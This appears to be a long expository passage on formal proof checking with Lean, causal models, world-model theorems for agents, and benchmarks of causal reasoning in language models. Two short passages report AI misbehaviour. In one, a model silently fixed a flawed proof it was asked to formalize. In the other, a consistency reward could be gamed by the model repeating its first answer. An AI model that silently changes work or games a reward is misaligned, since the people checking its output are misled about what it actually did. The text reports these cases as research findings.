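Most mathematics needs a richer language than plane geometry does. Lean is a programming language in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs, and its core program, the kernel, checks every step. A user builds a proof with tactics, short commands that change the list of known facts and remaining goals. For example, to prove that for any n there is a larger prime, the user can introduce p, the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, with one tactic. The user must then show that p is larger than n, which is true because otherwise p would divide both n! and n! +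 1, and therefore 1. Proofs can also use definitions and theorems from Mathlib, a large shared library.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which treats proving a theorem in Lean as a game. A network with 3 billion weights takes the current goals as input, suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need. A tree search tries the suggestions in Lean and explores the promising ones further, much as DeepMind's earlier AlphaZero did in chess and Go. The system loses one point for each tactic, so shorter proofs score higher. If a tactic splits a goal into parts that all need proving, only the longest branch counts. Branches of three and nine tactics score −9 from that point, while two branches of six score −6, although both pairs total twelve tactics. The system therefore learns to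 break a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

The network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then imitated some 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib. People have written far too few formal problems for reinforcement learning at this scale, so a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were presumably wrong, but that did little harm because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement. AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove it and learn from whether Lean accepted the proof. For a very hard problem, AlphaProof also generated variants and trained on them before returning to the original.

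At the 2024 Olympiad, experts translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand. Some required an answer as well as a proof, so the model Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied hundreds of guesses and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then proved three of the five, including one that only five contestants had solved, taking two to three days of computation on each. AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, which was one point short of gold and made them the first AI system to reach medal standard, with a silver. AlphaProof solved neither of the combinatorics problems, and on past Olympiad problems in that subject it solved only 20%, against more than 70% in algebra and number theory.

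In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned 35 points at the Olympiad with proofs in ordinary prose, without needing a geometry engine or a translation into Lean. Hubert and colleagues' statement that the Olympiad remained out of reach for language models was therefore already out of date when their paper appeared that November.

### Proofs too long to referee

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered since the 1930s whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without bound in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company set some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. About 100 agents first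 settled a related question about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them that result and passed useful findings between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents had a proof 88 hours after the start. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, spent another 17 hours writing and checking a Lean version.

The agents could run code, so they may have used symbolic software, but the formal proof came after the mathematics, which reverses AlphaProof's method. How much the agents relied on human work is disputed. OpenAI began after hearing rumours about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had spent almost a year on related problems. Willison (2026) reports that Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on drafts that the two had entered into its coding tool. OpenAI replied that nobody had accessed their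 data for this purpose, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use had helped to improve its models.

Buckmaster and Alpöge also relied on Lean. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), they published three results with Lean-checked proofs and held back another because its check had not finished.

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture that the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. The positions of these zeros govern how evenly the primes are spread. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge had worked with Claude for months and published only the 17 million lines of Lean code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Five days later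 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same theorems.

The long version of the proof would take a referee more than a working lifetime to read, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it within a day. Volunteers confirmed that Mathlib states the hypothesis correctly, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof. Two of those checkers come with a proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false theorem. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the work on university servers and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The shorter version also passed his checks.

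Human understanding of the proof has come more slowly. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen statements that it takes from the Lean proof without proving them.

### What a checker vouches for

A model can also write a formal proof that does not match the argument it was asked to formalize. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a deliberately faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative between −1 and 1. When asked to put this argument into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. The Lean proof was sound, but the original argument was still wrong.

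Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes release. For example, one lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the corresponding Lean code needs five. They don't say that the written proof is wrong, only that the Lean check doesn't verify it. They also show that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, but this is a worst-case result, and little follows from it about a typical paper. None of this matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. But a Lean certificate is weaker evidence than it looks that the model reasons well, because the model may have repaired or replaced its own argument while producing the accepted proof.

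Software verification, which means proving that a program behaves as intended, has a similar gap, because the proof has to apply to the code that people actually run. According to the Lean project's website, engineers working on Cedar, the language Amazon's cloud customers use to write access rules, prove properties of a model written in Lean and then compare its behaviour with the production code on many test cases. The evidence that the production code matches the model therefore comes from testing rather than proof.

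### Hybrid system or learned tool use

Two days after the Riemann announcement, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, credited much of the result not to the language model but to Alpöge's guidance, to Lean, which Marcus calls a "special-purpose symbolic AI solving system", and to Mathlib, more than two million lines of mathematics that people had formalised over years. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, lists AlphaGeometry among the tools of neuro-symbolic AI and calls the hope that reasoning will emerge from scale a "technically unfounded gamble".

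The checker matters so much here because even rare errors add up over a long proof. A model that made one uncorrected error per million lines would have about four chances in a hundred million of writing 17 million lines without any. Lean turns each error into a message that the model can act on, so a long proof can still succeed. The system also contains more of what Marcus asked for in his 2020 programme than a bare language model does. It joins a network to symbols, Mathlib gives it a store of abstract knowledge, and Lean's tactics include small solvers that do some of the reasoning, but it lacks the cognitive models.

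The rival reading is that scaling produced a network good enough to use a tool. Lean already existed when GPT-4 solved none of the 30 geometry problems, and pairing GPT-4 with a deduction engine solved only one more problem than the engine alone. Between then and 2026, the networks improved far more than the symbolic tools did. Proofs written in prose were enough for an Olympiad gold medal, and the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes work came last. This evidence suggests that the networks supply the ideas and most of the steps without built-in symbolic machinery, while Lean checks arguments too long for people or models to check reliably by eye. Marcus and Davis's *Insights for AI from the Human Mind*, in Communications of the ACM, counts even the champion Go program as a hybrid because it combined deep learning with tree search. By that standard the 2026 systems are clearly hybrids, but so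 is a chatbot with a calculator, so the label is little help in deciding what to build next.

Lean doesn't settle Fodor and Pylyshyn's question, which is about the network itself. Lean rejects a line that swaps two arguments of a function, so a model that writes long stretches of valid code is handling the kind of structure they had in mind. But Lean also discards failed attempts, so a finished proof doesn't show how often the network got the structure wrong along the way.

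Marcus compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which was impressive but did not carry over to much else, because he considers formal verification straightforward in mathematics and hard elsewhere. The comparison undersells Claude, which is a general-purpose model, whereas Deep Blue could only play chess. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a comment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about advanced AI, draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that the methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test. Both credit the success to checking, but they disagree about how much of the world can be checked. The Cedar software shows that formal verification can work outside mathematics, at least where someone can state precisely what the software must do. To prove that the pipe under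 the sink is leaking, a household robot would first need a model of how pipes, glasses and floors behave. Lean could check every deduction from that model, but not whether the model fits the kitchen.

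## Causal models and whether a capable agent must have one

According to Pearl, a useful model must predict what would happen if somebody acted. His mathematics makes that requirement exact, and since 2024 several groups have used it to prove that agents above a certain level of competence must have learned such a model. These proofs are the best argument that general AI needs causal knowledge, but how much they show depends on their assumptions.

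### Observing a variable and setting it

A structural causal model has a list of variables, an equation for each of them, and a probability distribution over outside influences. The equation for a variable V is

V = f(direct causes of V, U)

where U stands for everything outside the model that affects V. Take a comparison of kidney-stone treatments that British doctors published in 1986, with open surgery as treatment A and a procedure through a small puncture as treatment B. In a simple model of it, stone size depends only on outside influences, the doctor's choice of treatment depends on size, and recovery depends on both size and treatment. The equations run in one direction. A larger stone changes which treatment the doctor picks, but picking a different treatment doesn't change how large the stone was.

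To represent an intervention, one replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value. Pearl writes this as do(treatment = A). The other equations don't change, so patients still have the same stones, but stone size no longer influences treatment. *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (2024) compares the do-operator to a randomised controlled trial, in which chance rather than the doctor's judgment assigns the treatment.

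The 1986 doctors had no randomised trial, only records of which patients recovered:

| Stone size | Recovered with A | Recovered with B |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

B looks better overall, yet A did better for small stones and also for large ones. The reason is that doctors mostly gave A to patients with large stones, which are harder to treat. Stone size is a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. To estimate what would happen if everyone got the same treatment, one takes the recovery rate for each size and weights it by how common that size is among all patients:

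P(recovery | do(treatment = t)) = Σ_z P(recovery | treatment = t, size = z) · P(size = z)

Of the 700 patients, 51% had small stones and 49% had large ones. Weighting each treatment's success rates by these shares gives 0.93 × 0.51 + 0.73 × 0.49 ≈ 0.83 for A and 0.87 × 0.51 + 0.69 × 0.49 ≈ 0.78 for B, the reverse of the raw figures. The raw comparison went wrong because it weighted each treatment's results by the stone sizes of its own patients, and only 25% of A's patients had small stones, compared with 77% of B's.

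Adjusting is not always right, though. If the rows of the table instead recorded whether a patient got an infection after the operation, with the same counts, the treatment would be a cause of the infection, and adjusting for infection would remove part of the treatment's effect. With no confounders, the raw figures would be correct and B would be the better treatment. Because the counts are the same in both cases, telling them apart requires knowing that a stone has its size before the doctor chooses a treatment and that an infection comes afterwards.

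### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) calls them seeing, doing and imagining, while more formal texts, such as *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026), call them association, intervention and counterfactuals. Seeing covers questions such as how often patients who received B recovered, which was 83% of the time. Doing covers how often patients would recover if everyone received B, which is about 78%. Imagining covers particular cases, such as whether A would have worked for a patient with a small stone who received B and did not recover.

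A structural causal model answers the last kind of question in three steps. It uses what happened to the patient to narrow down the outside influences, replaces the treatment equation with A, and recomputes the outcome. A trial alone can't do this, however large. Suppose a perfect trial confirmed that 87% of patients with small stones recover with B and 93% with A. Everyone whom B cures might also recover with A, along with about half of those whom B fails. Or A might cure everyone whom B fails but fail some patients whom B would have cured. Both possibilities fit the trial results, so the chance that A would have worked for this patient could be anything from 48% to 100%.

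Answers at a higher level determine the answers below them. For example, Ibeling and Icard point out in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) that observing is just an intervention that changes nothing. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved in their causal hierarchy theorem that the reverse is almost never true. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Richens and Everitt summarise the result for the lower two levels by saying that even complete knowledge of the observational probabilities is almost always insufficient to answer all questions about interventions. "Almost always" means that if the numbers in a causal model were drawn at random from any smooth distribution, the chance of hitting an exception would be zero.

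More data of the same kind doesn't help, because seven million patient records would fit both the stone-size explanation and the infection explanation as well as 700 do. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, give the example that students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades. It doesn't follow that struggling students should work less, but ruling that out takes either expert knowledge or a different kind of data, such as an experiment.

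The theorem shows that observational data alone is not enough to answer every causal question. People sometimes overstate this as a claim that observational data can never answer one. The kidney-stone calculation estimated the effect of an intervention by combining observed counts with an assumption about what causes what.

### Text that reports experiments

A language model can learn about the effects of interventions in pretraining, even though it only predicts text and never intervenes on anything. Medical writing contains sentences such as "in a randomised trial, more patients recovered with A", which report the result of doing, and sentences such as "surgeons kept open surgery for the larger stones", which supply the assumption needed for the adjustment. A network that predicts such text well can learn both. A model trained only on the 700 patient records would be stuck at the level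 of seeing, because the theorem concerns records of the variables in question. The theorem places no such limit on learning from reports of experiments that other people ran.

Text is still a limited source of causal knowledge where nobody has done the experiment or worked out the mechanism. Another million articles reporting the same correlation add no information about the effects of interventions. Text also mixes reports of trials with headlines that present correlations as causes, so a model has to distinguish reliable claims from unreliable ones. Tests are needed to find out how well trained models do this.

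An agent can also learn about causes by acting. The household robot's test for a leak, for example, collects data at the level of doing. Lange and Kording note that acting makes causal learning far simpler and that people learn this way, although much research on causal learning studies the harder problem of learning from passive observation.

### Reading an agent's causal beliefs from its decisions

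None of this shows that an agent needs a causal model to act well. Many systems adapt to new situations without anything that looks like one, perhaps by relying on other regularities. Richens and Everitt, both at Google DeepMind, tested the idea mathematically. In their setup, an agent makes a decision and receives a payoff that depends on that decision and the state of its environment. The environment can then shift. A variable may be fixed at some value, moved by a constant amount or have its values swapped, and each change may occur with some probability. The agent learns which shift has occurred but gets no further training. Its regret is the difference between the best achievable average payoff and its own average payoff.

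Their main theorem is that if an agent decides optimally under all such shifts, its decisions alone determine the complete causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence the payoff. The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the best decision depends on the circumstances.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches from one action to another. Suppose the household robot must decide whether to fetch a mop before it can see the floor. Fetching the mop earns 3 points if the floor is wet and loses 1 point if it is dry, and staying put earns 0. An outsider who knows these payoffs wants to find out what the robot has learned about p, the probability that the floor gets wet when somebody switches on the dishwasher. In that case, the average payoff from fetching the mop is 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1. If the robot is told that someone has switched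 the dishwasher on and it fetches the mop, the outsider learns only that p is at least 0.25.

So the outsider tries a mixture. With probability q someone switches on the dishwasher and leaves the floor alone, and with probability 1 − q someone switches it on and makes sure that the floor is dry. Fetching the mop now has an average payoff of

q(4p − 1) − (1 − q) = 4pq − 1

which is positive only if q is above 1/(4p). If the robot stays put for small q and starts fetching the mop at q = 0.625, then p must be 0.4. Next the outsider repeats the procedure with the dishwasher switched off, this time mixing in wet floors because the robot would otherwise stay put, and finds a probability of 0.05. The two numbers differ, so running the dishwasher affects the floor. Finally the outsider leaves the dishwasher alone and finds that the floor is wet 12% of the time, which is only possible if the dishwasher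 runs 20% of the time, since 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.12. Continuing backwards along every chain of causes gives the whole model.

Real agents make mistakes, so a causal model can be recovered from their decisions only approximately. If the robot's regret can be up to 0.1 points, it might switch wherever the two options are within 0.1 of each other. A switch at q = 0.625 would then put p between 0.36 and 0.44. Richens and Everitt proved that for small regret the error grows in proportion to regret, and that weak causal links may be missing from the recovered graph. They also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret. In tests on 1,000 small simulated environments, their method recovered hidden causal structure from decisions alone.

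Together with the causal hierarchy theorem, this result limits what training can guarantee. Suppose a system has learned from records how often a disease and its symptoms occur together, and is then used in a ward where every patient has taken a drug that suppresses the symptoms. To keep diagnosing well, it must know that the disease causes the symptoms and that suppressing them doesn't cure the disease. If its training data can't show which causes which, no training method or amount of scale can guarantee good decisions after every shift of this kind. This is the strongest form of the causal camp's case, and it doesn't depend on how the system works inside.

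However, the theorem applies only to an agent that does well under every mixture of shifts to every relevant variable, and no AI system or doctor comes close to that. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer shifts to have learned part of the causal model, but they did not prove it. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decisions do not change the environment in ways that affect the payoff, which is true of diagnosis but not of most of what a robot does. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) report in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* that Ceriscioli and Mohan removed this assumption in 2025.

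### Agents that pursue many goals

In 1991 Brooks argued that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can come from perceiving and acting without an internal representation. Many capable agents are trained with model-free methods, in which nobody builds in a component that predicts the environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked whether such agents really lack a model, keeping the environment the same and varying the goals.

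The environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. The agent can see which state it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model here means an estimate of all those probabilities. A goal is a sequence of steps to complete in order, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a set of sequences of which the agent must complete at least one. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For some failure rate δ, the agent's probability of achieving each goal up to depth n must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

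Suppose the household robot at the sink succeeds in gripping a wet glass with probability 0.7, and an outsider wants to recover that number. The outsider gives the robot a choice between two goals. It can raise its left arm and then grip the glass ten times with at most k successes, or raise its right arm and then grip the glass ten times with more than k successes. The robot can't influence the count, because each attempt succeeds with the same probability, so the best it can do is choose the likelier goal, and the outsider can tell which one that is from the arm it raises.

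| k | At most k successes | More than k successes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% |
| 6 | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 62% | 38% |
| 8 | 85% | 15% |

As k increases, an optimal robot raises its right arm for values up to 6 and switches to its left at k = 7. The algorithm subtracts a half from the switching point and divides by the number of attempts, which gives 6.5/10 = 0.65. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome yields the whole model, and the outsider needs only the agent's first action in response to each goal.

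Richens and colleagues proved that the error in each estimated probability p is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Ten attempts give a depth of 21, because each attempt takes two steps and raising the arm takes one. With p = 0.7 and δ = 0, the error is at most about 0.145. A less competent robot can switch at the wrong place, but only where the two goals have similar chances of success. At k = 7 the worse goal is 62% as likely as the better one, so a robot with δ = 0.4 could raise its right arm there. It would have to switch at k = 8, which gives an estimate of 0.75.

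The bound also shrinks for poor agents if their goals are long enough. Even with δ = 0.9, an agent that meets the condition at a depth of about 1,700 must have learned p = 0.7 to within 0.05, whereas a perfect agent needs a depth of only 169. The bound is less useful for rare events. For an outcome that happens once in a thousand attempts, the bound at depth 169 is about 0.0035, more than three times the probability itself, so the agent may treat the outcome as impossible. Such an outcome may be the most important thing for a robot working near old pipes to know about.

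The experiment used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Richens and colleagues gave their agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience and then recovered the probabilities with a simpler version of the algorithm. It compares n successes in a row with k failures in a row. For the wet glass and n = 10, an optimal robot switches at k = 3, which gives an estimate of about 0.72. The average errors were:

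| Steps of experience | Goals of depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Longer goals hardly improved the models recovered from agents with little experience, presumably because those agents had learned the probabilities badly and querying them could not recover more than they had learned. All the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, yet the method still recovered fairly accurate models. It therefore seems to work under weaker conditions than the theorem assumes. But these agents planned with an explicit model estimated from their experience. The experiment shows that a model can be recovered from an agent's choices, but it is no evidence that model-free training produces one.

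### Where the theorems stop

Richens and colleagues also found that an agent doesn't need a world model if it only cares about the result of its next action. Such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities of different outcomes. To pick up the glass on the next move, the robot has to know that a rubber glove grips at least as well as a bare hand, but not how often either works. The proof uses the extreme case in which all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal and no choice can rule out any probability. World models become necessary when an agent has to compare sequences of steps.

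The 2025 theorem also requires less causal knowledge than the 2024 one. Suppose an alarm under the sink goes off whenever, and only when, there is a puddle. To carry out tasks in this kitchen, the robot only needs to know that closing the valve gets rid of both, not whether the puddle sets off the alarm or the alarm produces the puddle. But if the owner tapes over the sensor, the robot needs to know which causes which, or it may take the silence as a sign that the floor is dry. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than taking on new goals in a familiar one. The 2025 theorem still guarantees knowledge at the level of doing, but mainly about the agent's own actions.

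Both theorems show that an agent "contains" a model only in the sense that its behaviour determines one. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, the theorems don't show that the agent stores the model in a separate component or uses it to plan. A table listing the right first action for every goal would satisfy the 2025 theorem, although for a real kitchen it would be too large to write or store. A network that has to compress its experience would plausibly learn something closer to the mechanism, but the proof doesn't establish this.

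The theorems also don't explain where the variables come from. They start from a fixed list of variables or states, which an agent in a real kitchen wouldn't be given. Lange and Kording criticise structural causal models on similar grounds. They argue that people easily apply what they know about cups to bowls, and that such analogies are awkward to express in equations for particular variables. People also make up new causal models on the spot when they meet something unfamiliar. Lange and Kording want research to aim for models that are good enough to act on rather than for guarantees that a model is uniquely correct.

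### Extensions in 2026

Several papers of 2026 relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) covers agents that cannot see the whole state and agents that act partly at random. Randomness turns out to give an agent only a little room to do without a world model, although a randomised method can sometimes solve a problem with less understanding than a deterministic one needs. With δ = 0.2, an agent must give more than half its probability to the likelier goal once that goal's chance exceeds 62.5%. For the wet glass, this forces it to favour the right arm at k = 6 and the left arm at k = 8, so the switch between arms can still be seen.

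The drawback is that δ must be below one half. The chances of the two goals add up to one, so an agent that tosses a coin between them succeeds half the time whatever k is. If it only had to do half as well as the best agent, it could pass while knowing nothing about glasses. Cifuentes also simplified the goals. With ten attempts, the original pair of goals covers all 1,024 possible orders of success and failure, whereas a version of the new proof needs only goals with two alternatives each.

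A more serious problem is that no realistic agent is equally good at everything. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, proved that if an agent is not optimal and acts only on the current state and goal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, on which it fails more often than that. They therefore look at one transition at a time. If the agent does well on goals whose difficulty depends only on gripping the wet glass, it must know how likely the grip is to succeed, even if it is entirely wrong about the oven. An agent on the web might likewise need an accurate model of the login step and little else.

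Their error bound for a single transition is

(1/(2(n + 1))) · 1/(1 − 2δ) + (δ/(1 − 2δ)) · p(1 − p)

For a perfect robot and ten attempts at gripping the glass, this bound gives 0.045, compared with 0.145 from the 2025 theorem. But for an imperfect agent, the second term does not shrink as the goals get longer. With δ = 0.1 and p = 0.7 it stays at 0.026, so over several hundred attempts the 2025 bound becomes tighter. The procedure also needs the true probability as an input. It can certify that an agent is right about something people have already measured, which is useful before deployment, but it can't be used to find out what the agent knows about an unfamiliar environment.

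Yamin and colleagues dropped the assumption that the agent learns which environment it is in. If two environments look the same at some point but require different actions there, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must remember something that distinguishes them. A robot that moves between two houses, one of which has valves that close the wrong way, has to remember what happened when it last turned one. Yamin and colleagues built a small maze in which the up and down controls were sometimes swapped. An agent without memory reached the right end 19% of the time, less than the 50% it would have got by guessing, because conflicting experience kept it from settling on either direction. Agents with memory succeeded 75% to 88% of the time, and an agent that was given the answer succeeded every time.

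Yamin and colleagues then tested whether a simple classifier could tell from an agent's internal state which version of the maze it was in. When the agent first reached the fork, the classifier did no better than chance. After the agent had tried one direction and come back, the classifier was right at least 97% of the time for agents with memory, but still at chance for the one without. The agents had learned to find out how their controls worked by using them, although nobody had built in a variable for it. However, the maze was tiny, and they designed it to satisfy their theorem's conditions.

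### Learned or built in

Richens and colleagues argue that their theorem removes a key motivation for model-free training, because an agent can't avoid learning a world model, and that it favours designs with an explicit one. The theorem supports the first claim better than the second. If every sufficiently general agent learns a world model whatever its design, engineers can also leave the model to training, as Sutton would recommend, rather than build it in.

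An explicit model could still be easier to learn, inspect or plan with. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) shows one way to plan with such a model. The planner is given the causal structure but not which shift has occurred, so it keeps updating probabilities over both the current state and the possible shifts. The problem keeps the mathematical form that existing planning methods rely on, so those methods still apply. However, someone has to provide the causal structure first, and specifying it for a kitchen would be most of the work.

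*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) offers a rare direct comparison of learned world models with and without the correct causal graph built in. When both kinds were trained on matched data and could observe everything, they made similar errors in unfamiliar conditions. The graph did help when the layout changed, and when the models could see only part of the environment, where it kept errors from spreading. The paper also describes learning robust causal representations from raw, correlated sensor readings with few interventions as practically intractable. A household robot has much the same handicaps, since it sees only part of the kitchen, through noisy sensors, and can't repeat damaging experiments such as flooding the floor to learn their effects.

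## Causal reasoning in trained models

In *The Book of Why* (2018), Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie held that machine learning had not got past seeing, the first of Pearl's three levels of seeing, doing and imagining. Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, asked Pearl whether that was still true, and Pearl answered that chatbots had made him reconsider. He had tried ChatGPT on a puzzle from the book, in which a captain gives a signal, two soldiers fire and a prisoner dies. The question is whether the prisoner would have lived if the first soldier had held back. ChatGPT digressed about the danger of shooting people, but after some prompting it explained that the second soldier's shot would have killed the prisoner anyway, an answer Pearl graded A+.

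He attributed the success to the training text, which contains causal information that people had already worked out. He did not think ChatGPT had a causal model of its own. He thought that anyone who asked it a problem about inoculations with the same causal structure would have to coach it again from scratch.

In January 2026 Pearl was still arguing that language models will not lead to general AI, in a conversation with Harris (2026) titled *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*. He gives his reasons at more length to Peterman in *Turing Award Winner*. He says a language model never looks at patients who smoke, only at what doctors have written about them, and summarises those doctors' world models. He proposes giving a system raw data on patients, smoking and cancer, letting it run some experiments, and seeing what it can find out without the articles, a test he expects language models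 to fail.

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) had already set out this view in an academic paper, *Causal Parrots*. "Altitude lowers temperature" is a causal fact, and a model trained on text learns which such sentences go with which questions. It can then answer correctly from correlation alone, because the correlation is between statements about causes rather than between measurements of altitude and temperature. On this account, a language model repeats causal knowledge but cannot produce any.

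Early evidence for causal reasoning in language models came from Kıcıman and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*. Methods using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 picked the cause out of a pair of variables 97% of the time, 13 points better than earlier algorithms, and got 92% on a set of counterfactual questions. But the models worked from the names of the variables, not from data about them, and GPT-4 could recite parts of the cause-and-effect test from memory. The counterfactual questions were also simple. Each typically has one premise and asks what would have followed without it, as Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) point out in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*. A model that only repeats causal claims from its training text could do well on both tests, so these scores don't refute Zečević and colleagues.

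Zhao and colleagues also describe errors that look much like parroting. Early GPT models tended to infer causal links where there were none, perhaps because writers mark causes with phrases like "lead to" but rarely mention that two events are unrelated.

### Telling inference from recall

Researchers have a few ways to make recall useless. They can invent the variables, so that no document mentions them. They can alter familiar facts, so that the remembered answer is wrong. And they can write down a causal model first and compute the right answer from it, so that nobody has to trust a human marker's intuition. CLadder, a set of about 10,000 yes-or-no questions by Jin, Chen and colleagues (2023), combines all three. Here is an item in that style:

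> Every creature on an imaginary island either has or lacks each of four traits: mive, dax, tolb and wug. Mive affects dax and wug. Dax affects tolb, and tolb affects wug. Nothing else affects these traits, and nobody can observe mive. Half of the creatures have dax. Tolb occurs in 80% of creatures with dax and in 20% of those without. Wug occurs in 40% of creatures with both dax and tolb, 20% of those with dax only, 80% of those with tolb only and 60% of those with neither. If someone gave dax to every creature, would wug be more common than if no creature had it?

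The correlations suggest not. Among creatures with dax, 36% have wug (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20%), compared with 64% of those without dax (0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 60%). But mive may be causing that gap, and since nobody can observe mive, the adjustment that worked for kidney stones can't be used here.

Following dax's effect on wug through tolb avoids this problem. Mive does not act on tolb directly, so the rise in tolb from 20% without dax to 80% with it is caused by dax. Tolb in turn raises wug by 20 points, both among creatures with dax (from 20% to 40%) and among those without (from 60% to 80%). Comparing creatures with the same dax status removes mive's influence, because mive is linked to tolb only through dax. Giving dax to every creature rather than none therefore raises wug by 0.6 × 20 = 12 points, from 44% to 56%, so the answer is yes.

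Models can't recall the answers to CLadder's questions, but they can recall the method from textbooks, which seems fair because people learn it there too. GPT-4 answered about 62% of the questions correctly, where guessing gets about half. It got about 70% when the prompt guided it through drawing the graph, naming the type of question and finding the formula. These scores are three years old, so they are better evidence of what Pearl was looking at in 2023 than of what models can do today.

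Altered facts allow a check that takes less work, because a model can alter the facts itself. In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) have a model answer a question, change something in it and answer again, then undo the change and answer a third time. For example, a baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each, which makes 96 rolls. If one tray burns, 88 are left. If the tray had not burned, the answer should be 96 again. Lin and colleagues call a match between the first and last answers double counterfactual consistency, and checking for it requires no answer key.

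Lin and colleagues tested six small open models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. On grade-school word problems, most models were more often accurate than consistent, which they read as a sign of memorised answers. On questions about short computer programs, the reverse was true. The researchers acknowledge that a model that sees its first answer can be consistent by repeating it, and when they used consistency as a training reward, they had to stop early, before the model learned to do this. A model may also be inconsistent only because it rewrites the question badly. The check seems more useful as a filter. When models tried again until their first and last answers agreed, which took about four attempts on average, their accuracy improved. Much larger models have since replaced all six, so the results provide little evidence about the best systems.

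### Questions with no single answer

Most real what-if questions don't include percentages. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 of them from sites such as Quora and the science blog *xkcd What If*, including one about what would have happened if people had never widely adopted smartphones. These questions have no single right answer, so the study graded the explanations. GPT-5.4 turned each answer into a graph of claims and causal links and judged what share of the links the answer stated and supported. It also graded each answer against a list of points specific to the question. The final score, out of 100, is the average of the two grades.

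GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models at 64.6, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.1, and the weakest scored 52.0. All six did better on causal links in scientific and technical questions than in historical and social ones. Among answers that scored below 60, the most common fault was a missing step between cause and consequence, which affected 49% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 70% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Some answers also slipped back into real-world conditions. For example, an essay on life without smartphones might describe people ordering taxis through an app. This happened in about 15% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 30% to 39% of the other models'.

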